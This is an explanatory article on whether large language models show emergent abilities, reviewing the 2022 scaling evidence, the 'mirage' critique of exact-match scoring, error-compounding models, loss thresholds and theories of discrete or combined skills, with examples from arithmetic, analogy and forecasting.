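# Emergent abilities of large language models: the evidence from counting, analogy and forecasting

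## What it means to call an ability emergent

An emergent ability of a large language model is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that the smaller models' scores do not predict it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the term this meaning, which is still the most common one. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs trained to predict text. Their developers write no rules for adding numbers or estimating the odds of an election result, yet the models do both. Whether such abilities come without warning matters in practice. An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software flaws, which would be harder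 to handle than a gradual improvement.

### Tokens, loss and scale

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that start out random and are adjusted during training. The training program runs the model on real text and shifts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Nobody enters facts or grammatical rules by hand. The finished parameters still look like billions of random numbers, as CSET notes, and developers find out what the model can do by testing it afterwards.

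The pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave every correct token one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. Lower is better.

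Scale means the size of a training run, measured in parameters, tokens of training text, or computing operations (FLOPs). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ that Wei and colleagues list. As scale grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve, and researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Sudden jumps on particular tasks came as a surprise because the loss falls so regularly.

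This first stage produces a base model, which simply continues whatever text it receives. A user can get it to do a task by putting a few solved examples before a new question, so that the model continues the pattern. This is called few-shot prompting, and it does not change the model's parameters. Developers usually train the base model further, on written instructions and on human ratings of its answers, until it responds to requests. Many recent models have also been trained to reason before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes large gains in mathematics, coding and science to these "reasoning systems", which use extra computing power to generate intermediate steps. When a model writes such steps out as text, they are called its visible reasoning, or chain of thought. All this complicates comparisons between models, because when a large model with further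 training succeeds where a small base model fails, the two differ in more than size.

### The 2022 definition and its evidence

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. They trace the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. This definition alone would also cover a skill that grows slowly from nothing as models get larger. As CSET points out, the paper adds two conditions elsewhere: scores stay near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rise well above chance, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

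For their survey, Wei and colleagues gathered existing results from five model families (OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla) and plotted scores against training compute. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until 68 billion. Scores for unscrambling the letters of a word followed the same pattern at about the same scale. For three-digit addition alone, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

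The table lists some of the thresholds that Wei and colleagues reported. Each threshold is the scale at which performance on a task first rose clearly above chance or a technique first helped.

| Task or technique | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
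| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Visible reasoning on math word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Eight-digit addition with written intermediate steps, after further training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

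Word in Context is probably the best case for unpredictability, because GPT-3's own developers guessed wrong about what would improve performance on it. Scores stayed flat as the model grew, and the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. The developers suspected the architecture and suggested one that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without that change, using roughly eight times GPT-3's training compute.

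It is harder to tell how sudden the jumps were. The survey has no Gopher models between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so an ability said to emerge at 280 billion could have appeared anywhere in that fortyfold gap. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, expect that models of intermediate size would have shown a smooth transition. That is also a conjecture, but the published data points cannot rule it out. Wei and colleagues conceded that scores without partial credit can hide gradual gains, and later critics made this their main argument.

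The thresholds also varied between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, though the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not, perhaps because of better training data. Training on instructions at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but other teams soon got similar behavior from models with 11 billion and then 1.3 billion. A threshold therefore depends on how the models are built as well as on the task, as Wei and colleagues noted.

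### Three claims that share the word

Under the 2022 definition, an ability is emergent if the score rises suddenly with scale. People often also claim that the model can do something nobody explicitly trained it to do. That is a different claim, about the training data and the developers' intentions, and it can be made about a single model.

Rogers and Luccioni show that this second claim is ambiguous. It can mean that the training text held nothing from which the model could have learned the ability, which would be remarkable, or only that the developers did not know what the text contained. ChatGPT's plausible-looking chess moves are emergent only in the weaker sense, since the web is full of chess transcripts it could have learned from. Some authors use "emergent" for anything a model picks up in pretraining, which Rogers and Luccioni would call a learned property.

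The third claim comes from the study of complex systems. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that emergence requires a compact description that replaces a mass of detail and still predicts what the system does. Their standard case is a fluid. In principle one could follow the position and momentum of every molecule, but a few bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass predict the flow, and the individual molecules drop out of the calculation. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that explains how it performs a task without reference to billions of separate parameters. They list five signs, of which at least some should be present:

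- a new internal organization that appears as the system grows
- a rapid change of phase, like freezing
- compressed internal representations that the system actually uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- the use of abilities from one task on different tasks

On this view, a jump in test scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A program that works only once its last part is in place also goes from failure to success in one step, but Krakauer and colleagues don't consider that emergent. Their main candidate for emergence involves no growth in scale. Researchers trained a small network called OthelloGPT only on legal move sequences from the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues hesitate even over this case, because another study described the supposed board model as a large "bag of heuristics" and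 they judge the evidence that the network relies on the board model to be weak.

Krakauer and colleagues set a strict standard because they think learning makes emergence harder to establish. CSET, by contrast, calls everything a neural network learns emergent, because people design only the network's structure and its training procedure. Molecules follow simple rules, so any order that appears among them was not built in. A language model takes in an enormous amount of already structured human text, and training adjusts all of its parts, so an impressive ability may in effect have been programmed in through that text. The two accounts differ little on the facts, but CSET's usage is too broad to distinguish one ability from another, while the stricter usage at least gives researchers something to look for.

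### What people claim for counting, analogy and forecasting

Counting mostly belongs under the second claim. Krakauer and colleagues cite numerical understanding as an example of an ability called emergent because models had no explicit training for it. There is little evidence that counting improves suddenly as models get larger. Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks of BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, by hand. They put object counting among the tasks that improved smoothly with model size, and found that performance on another counting task did not track size. The well-known jumps were in arithmetic, a different skill. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured the longest row of identical items that each of 205 models could count. This limit correlates with scale, but scale does not explain it, and the median rose only 1.6-fold across release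 years. Each model loses count abruptly past a certain length, but that drop comes from lengthening the task and does not imply a sudden difference between small and large models.

The best-known claim about analogy is also that the ability appeared without direct training. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a GPT-3 variant four kinds of analogy problem. One was a set of number puzzles they had invented, so neither the model nor the students they compared it with could have seen them before. The model was more accurate than the average student on those puzzles, and they concluded that it had "an emergent ability to find zero-shot solutions", meaning solutions without direct training on the task. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response: Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the tests could not establish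 this. The dispute is about what the model had already learned, so plotting performance against model size would not settle it. The variant had also received instruction training and human feedback, and since earlier variants did well on some of the tasks, Webb and colleagues thought several factors had contributed.

Analogy also has some support as an emergent ability under the 2022 definition. In the BIG-Bench sorting, tasks labeled "analogical reasoning" had the highest share of emergent cases of any label, and models scored near chance on a test of analogical similarity until PaLM. Two of the paper's authors judged by eye which tasks were emergent, and most labels covered fewer than twenty tasks, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

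Forecasting shows little sign of a jump. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of questions about future events, scores models by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. In the benchmark's first results, the score improved roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, by about 0.028 for each tenfold increase. The fit is loose (a correlation of −0.67, p = 0.046) and could hide considerable unevenness. Later progress also looks gradual. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimated in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate records, according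 to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system searches for news and combines several models, so its result is weak evidence of what scale alone achieves.

### The evidence each claim would need

To show a sudden rise, researchers would want models with the same training data and design, at closely spaced sizes around the supposed threshold. They would need enough test questions to tell a score of zero from one slightly above it, and more than one way of scoring. To show that the rise was unpredictable, they would also need to forecast the large model's score from the small models' results before anyone tested the large one.

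Showing that a model has an ability it was not trained for requires evidence about its training text, which outsiders cannot see for most commercial models. Rogers and Luccioni argue that even with open data, there is still no method for tracing an output back to everything in the text that could have supported it. Searching for exact copies of test questions misses near-copies, and even a newly written test may resemble something the model has read. Counterfactual tasks, which change one convention of a familiar task, such as the order of the alphabet, are a partial substitute for this evidence. If the model still succeeds, it did not simply recall the answer, though it may well have learned the general skill from similar examples.

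Test scores alone cannot establish the complex-systems claim, which also requires evidence from inside the network. Berti and colleagues ask three questions: whether a small internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether changing that mechanism changes the behavior, and whether the mechanism predicts the behavior well enough that researchers can ignore the individual parameters. Interpretability work has begun to answer these questions for a few abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues listed have not been tested this way.

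## How a scoring rule can produce a sudden jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps may come from the way researchers score answers. According to the paper, a model's chance of getting each token right rises gradually with scale, but an all-or-nothing score makes the improvement look sudden. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024).

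### From one token to a whole answer

Exact match gives credit only when the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then $p^L$, while the expected number of correct tokens is $pL$. For an answer of five tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected correct tokens |
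| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 4.95 |

Raising $p$ from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the number of tokens the model gets right but adds only 3 percentage points to exact match, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 56 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might well conclude that the ability had appeared somewhere between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$.

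To bring in scale, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$. With positive constants $a$ and $c$, the loss is $(N/c)^{-a}$. Since the loss on a token is $-\log p$, it follows that $p = \exp(-(N/c)^{-a})$, and

$$\text{Exact match}(N) \approx p^L = \exp\left(-L\,(N/c)^{-a}\right).$$

This formula changes smoothly. The power law is only an illustration, and another smooth decline in loss would work as well. The paper also uses a gentler score, token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. Its expected value is roughly $L(1-p)$, so it improves about as gradually as $p$ does.

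The formula fits one of the best-known jumps fairly well. Berti and colleagues cite GPT-3's rise from 1% to 8% to 80% on three-digit addition as the model grew. Fitting the curve to the two smaller models gives $a \approx 0.78$ and a predicted score of 72% for the largest. Because the 1% and 8% are rounded, the predicted score could be anywhere from 60% to 83%. So the leap from 8% to 80% is about what smooth improvement would produce. However, this check was made after the fact, on a single task, with a curve chosen because it has the right shape.

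### Small tests and logarithmic axes

A test with too few questions can make a weak model appear to have no ability. The model in the table with $p = 0.25$ has a true exact-match rate of about 0.1%. On a test of 200 questions, its chance of getting even one right is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%, so it will usually score zero. The test would need about 3,000 questions to give the model a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution. They add that testing too few large models can make a curve look steeper than it is.

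Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, found such hidden successes by asking small models the same question up to 100,000 times, until an answer passed. One task was to name a movie from a string of emoji, which other researchers had cited as an emergent ability. Small models that would score zero on a conventional test had success rates on the order of 1 in 100,000, and the rates rose steadily with model size. Although the largest of these models had only 2.4 billion parameters, the result shows that repeated scores of zero can hide real improvement. The method doesn't help with multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses obscure any small gain.

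The horizontal axis can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Researchers usually plot scale logarithmically, so that equal distances stand for equal multiples. Suppose a score is exactly proportional to the number of parameters and reaches 100% at 175 billion. It is then 0.7% at 1.3 billion parameters, 4% at 6.7 billion and 7% at 13 billion. The plot is a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis it is almost flat through those three points and then rises steeply.

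Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, rejects the idea that plotting model size on a logarithmic axis explains the jumps. Wei, the first author of the 2022 survey, replotted its arithmetic results on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also defends the logarithmic axis as natural because developers increase model sizes by multiples. The PaLM models, for example, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The linear plot is of limited use to methodologists because it squeezes all the small models into one corner, where a steep rise is visible but hard to measure.

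*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of Stanford slides by the ReFORM Reading Group, gives the exact-match formula on a logarithmic axis as $y = \exp(-Ae^{-ax})$, where $x = \log N$. The length of the answer affects only $A$, so a longer answer shifts the curve to the right without making it steeper. This puts the flat part across the model sizes that researchers happened to test. The steepness depends only on $a$. Going from 1% to 90% takes 44 times as many parameters if $a$ is 1, and about 1,900 times as many if $a$ is 0.5. The argument therefore explains a sharp jump only where the loss on the task's own answers falls quickly with scale.

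### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic. They had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance. On answers of four or five digits, exact match jumped as the models got larger, while token edit distance improved much more gradually. When they added test questions, they found that every model beat chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ implies.

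This is good evidence that the scoring rule shapes the curve, but weak evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth. The data include no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. Berti and colleagues also see irregularities in the edit-distance curves and object that the match between formula and data is only "qualitative", with no error bounds or statistical tests. They point out that the plot with the added questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks mild. That rise in exact match did happen, and the formula offers a reason for it.

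The next test used published results from BIG-Bench. If jumps came from the models, they should show up under any reasonable metric; if they came from scoring, they should cluster under harsh ones. To find candidates, Schaeffer and colleagues took the scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$ of successively larger models and computed

$$\text{emergence score} = \pm\,\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}},$$

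which is large when the total change dwarfs the typical step between neighboring sizes. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-sorted list the number was 4, and two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems unless we know how many tasks use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most of the jumps will appear under them, whatever the cause. Berti and colleagues also consider the cutoff for the emergence score, which they give as 100, far too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task would produce an emergence score of only 8.5.

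Schaeffer and colleagues made a more direct comparison using Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. They took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gave to the right option, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues counted three tasks in this comparison, so it shows that the effect occurs but is weak evidence of how common it is. Multiple comparisons are also a problem, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations, a few of which would probably look emergent by chance.

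Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Similar jumps appeared when networks had to classify every handwritten digit in a set correctly to succeed, and when transformers, the type of network behind language models, had to do the same with handwritten characters. These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to create a jump, but not that it created the jumps reported in language models.

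### What users need and what forecasters need

Public accounts of the paper made stronger claims than the paper did. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". According to CSET, the US House science committee wrote that the 2022 claims had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". The paper says only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

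Wei replies that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. While 37 may be closer than −2.591, it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo argues instead for measuring how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third.

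Token edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic because it can reward useless answers and penalize near misses. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is a token, a model that answers 2724 has made only one token error but is off by 7,000. A model that answers 9999 when the sum is 10000 is off by one but needs five corrections.

I­n defense of the metric, it doesn't have to be useful to users to be useful to researchers.

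Wei accepted that a smooth substitute score would matter a great deal if it let people predict the score they care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. The 2022 survey had already found that loss on the test answers improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. That finding had not made it possible to predict when accuracy would rise sharply.

CSET notes that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after they saw the jumps. The right breakdown is obvious for addition, since the answer is a string of digits, but nobody knows which measurable parts to track for a task such as planning a biological attack, CSET's example. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, makes the same point with a hurdler. The height an athlete can jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of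 clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply, so measuring height removes the surprise. But many real tasks, especially ones that involve reasoning, require a series of successes, and people may not know the steps until a model has completed them.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities were "still unpredictable" because the paper does not explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. Researchers have since developed methods for predicting large models' accuracy from that of smaller ones, with mixed success.

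### Whether errors are independent

The derivation assumes that one token error does not make another more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this assumption is false, and they rely on the formula only for the general shape of the curves.

For a single question, token probabilities compound even if the tokens are not independent. The probability that a model writes a particular answer is exactly the product of the probabilities it gives each token, given the correct tokens before it. Hu and colleagues start from this product. It applies to one fixed wording, so questions with several acceptable answers are more complicated.

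The formula is less accurate when $p$ is averaged over questions of mixed difficulty. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, with $p = 0.99$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.5$. For five-token answers, exact match is 95% on the easy half and 3% on the hard half, or 49% overall. Putting the average $p$ of 0.745 into the formula gives only 23%. Accuracy on a mixed test tends to rise more gently than the formula predicts, because different questions become solvable at different scales.

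Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, measured how accuracy falls with length. They gave three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, including adding numbers, reversing lists and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The independent formula fit poorly. They argue that errors are correlated because the model uses the same slightly wrong parameters at every step, so that a token it misreads early on keeps distorting what follows. Their own formula has two fitted quantities, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of plausible directions in which the model can go wrong. When $q$ is 2, accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

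$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{1}{r c^2}\right).$$

If a model gets half its answers right at some length, independent errors would give 71% accuracy at half that length, while this formula gives 94%. At twice the length, the two give 25% and 16%, and at eight times the length, 0.4% and 1%. Compared with independent errors, then, the formula has accuracy stay high for longer and drop faster, but remain higher at very long lengths. The formula fit well in almost every case. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, but it worked again once the prompt prescribed a method.

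These experiments varied task length, not model size, so they test only one step in the argument. Their results modify that step but do not overturn it. If the noise rate falls smoothly as models grow, accuracy at a fixed length still rises from near zero to near one, along a somewhat different curve. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov (2025) proposes the larger correction that errors matter mainly at a few key tokens, so the effective $L$ may be much smaller than the length of the text and may even stop growing. Compounding would then explain less of a jump on long answers than the length of those answers suggests.

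Errors can also compound across steps of reasoning. For *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) wrote 100 questions about Korean dates, ages and zodiac signs that take up to seven steps. Final scores stayed near zero at lower levels of training compute, then rose sharply. For each step, the researchers fitted a straight line to the weaker models' accuracy and used it to predict the accuracy of the five best models. The predictions worked for every intermediate step and failed only at the last, which in the zodiac questions is a simple division. They concluded that errors had accumulated across the steps. That is plausible, though comparing the product of the step accuracies with the final scores would be a stronger check. The test is also small, so a model that solves 1% of such questions in the long run would score zero on 100 of them more than a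 third of the time.

### Jumps that compounding does not explain

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model makes a single choice and there is nothing to compound. Wei and colleagues raised this in 2022, when they called harsh scoring an incomplete explanation. Here the jump would come from a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark counts a continuous score as a success only above some cutoff. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 0.40 to 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60, its grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. This makes the score on a whole test jump only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same scale.

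Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that these grades also depend on the probability the model gives to each wrong option, so smooth progress on the right option is not enough to predict them. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still get the question wrong if a wrong option has gained more probability. This follow-up, which has the same first author as the 2023 paper, makes the jumps look less predictable than that paper suggested.

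Some jumps also remain when the score isn't all-or-nothing. Wei shows that the loss has a large kink when models transcribe words into the phonetic alphabet, and that several BIG-Bench metrics with partial credit rise sharply at the same scale as exact match. He also cites tasks on which scores fall as models grow, then rise sharply. The simple formula can't produce that pattern, since $p^L$ rises whenever $p$ does.

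Hu and colleagues tested compounding more strictly. If each step of a task follows the smooth law above, then $\log(-\log(\text{success rate}))$ falls along a straight line as $\log N$ grows. They proved that for a task made of several such steps, the fall must become less steep, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest one eventually limits the success rate. On five of eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, the fall instead became steeper with size. The success rate rose smoothly but faster than compounding steps allow. Each task had only 20 questions, and the other three tasks lacked usable measurements for the smallest models, but this early result suggests that in some tasks the rate of improvement itself changes as models grow.

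*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases. The exceptions include tipping points that Du and colleagues found in 2024 under continuous metrics and linked to the level of pretraining loss.

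## What could make an ability appear suddenly

Researchers have proposed several causes for the jumps that persist under scores that give partial credit. The proposals overlap, and more than one could apply to the same ability. Most of the experiments used models that are tiny by the standards of 2026, because telling a real jump from chance can require training the same model dozens of times.

### Loss thresholds

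The varying thresholds in the 2022 survey showed that model size alone is a poor guide to ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted scores against pretraining loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, for up to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 datasets.

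On eight of the datasets, which included trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were the MMLU exam questions, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K math word problems. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss.

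Du and colleagues describe such a task with a threshold $\eta$. The score, with chance set to zero, is $f(L)$ when the loss $L$ is below $\eta$ and zero otherwise. With a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The score therefore leaves zero when $N$ passes $N_0(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$. A threshold in loss looks like a threshold in size to anyone who plots size.

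*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the model gave to the right answer, to rule out a scoring effect. That probability also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but it can improve just because a model spreads its probability more evenly. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5 (summed over the options; lower is better), while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Models whose loss was still above the threshold did no better than 0.75.

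This is good evidence that scoring does not explain everything, at least for multiple-choice exams. Du and colleagues did not run the same check on GSM8K, which they scored by exact match. Scores also climb gradually after the threshold, rather than leaping as people usually imagine. The threshold of 2.2 holds only for their tokenizer and training text, and they are not sure why these four tasks share it. They suspect the reason is difficulty, because a reading test with the same multiple-choice format as MMLU improved from the start.

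### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Pretraining loss is an average over every kind of prediction, so it could fall smoothly even if each skill arrived all at once. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that knowledge and skills come in discrete units, which a model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most frequently used units first. They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the $k$-th unit matters for a share

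$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of all predictions, where the constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to one. If learning a unit lowers the loss on those predictions from $b$ to $a$, a model with the first $n$ units has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to model size, and the formula becomes an ordinary scaling law. With $\alpha = 1$ it gives these values:

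| Units learned | Share of predictions that need the latest unit | Avoidable loss remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.006% | 0.6% |

Learning the hundredth unit removes only 0.006% of the avoidable loss, too little to notice on a loss curve. But on the few predictions that need that unit, the loss drops from $b$ to $a$ in one step. A task should therefore improve suddenly if it depends on a single unit or on units close together in the learning order, and gradually if its units are spread throughout that order.

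Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, a small network had to compute whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, following a power law. Networks failed at a given subtask below a certain size or amount of data and succeeded above it, while the average loss fell smoothly. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers built the discrete subtasks and the power law into the problem.

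The results on real text were less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens using Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same text. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several. This pattern could arise because most tokens depend on many units, but gradual learning would explain it equally well. The researchers call discreteness "probably our riskiest assumption" and add that even the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

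They also tried to find the units by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the model's parameters in training. If the groups corresponded to units, their sizes should have followed a power law in rank with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

The theory also links model size to training time, which allows a stricter test. If the loss falls with size as $N^{-\alpha}$, it should fall more slowly with the number of training steps, with exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory often predicts the exponent for size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. An alternative in which the $n$-th skill takes time proportional to $n$ to learn makes the two exponents equal, which seems closer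 to published results. Under this alternative, skills could still be discrete, but models would learn the rare ones sooner than Michaud and colleagues assumed.

### Tasks that need several skills

A task may come late because it needs several skills at once. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, worked out how late. They imagine that understanding any passage of text takes a random handful of skills, and they define competence at a skill as the share of multiple-choice questions that a model gets right on passages that need it. They don't try to explain how training works. They take a published scaling law as given:

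$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.61 reflects the unpredictability of language itself, since human writers could continue most sentences in several ways. Only the other two terms reflect the model's mistakes. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.86, and with ten times as much of both it gives 1.73. The total falls by only 7%, but the avoidable part halves, from 0.25 to 0.12. Small changes in loss can therefore go with large changes in what a model gets right.

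Arora and Goyal's main result is that when the avoidable loss falls by a factor of $k$, the model's guaranteed competence at combinations of $k$ skills matches its previous competence at single skills. So if a model handles single skills reasonably well, ten times the parameters and text should bring pairs to the same level, and another tenfold increase in both should bring sets of four. Each step takes about a hundred times the compute. On this theory, competence at combinations arrives late but improves gradually, which Arora and Goyal prefer to call "slow emergence".

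The theory also bears on whether models can do things they never saw in training. With 10,000 basic skills there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four, far more than there are tokens in the training text of the model above. A model competent at even a tenth of those sets would have to combine skills in ways it had not seen in training. But this is a mathematical result about an idealized language, and it depends on skills mixing at random and on error on the multiple-choice questions closely tracking the avoidable loss.

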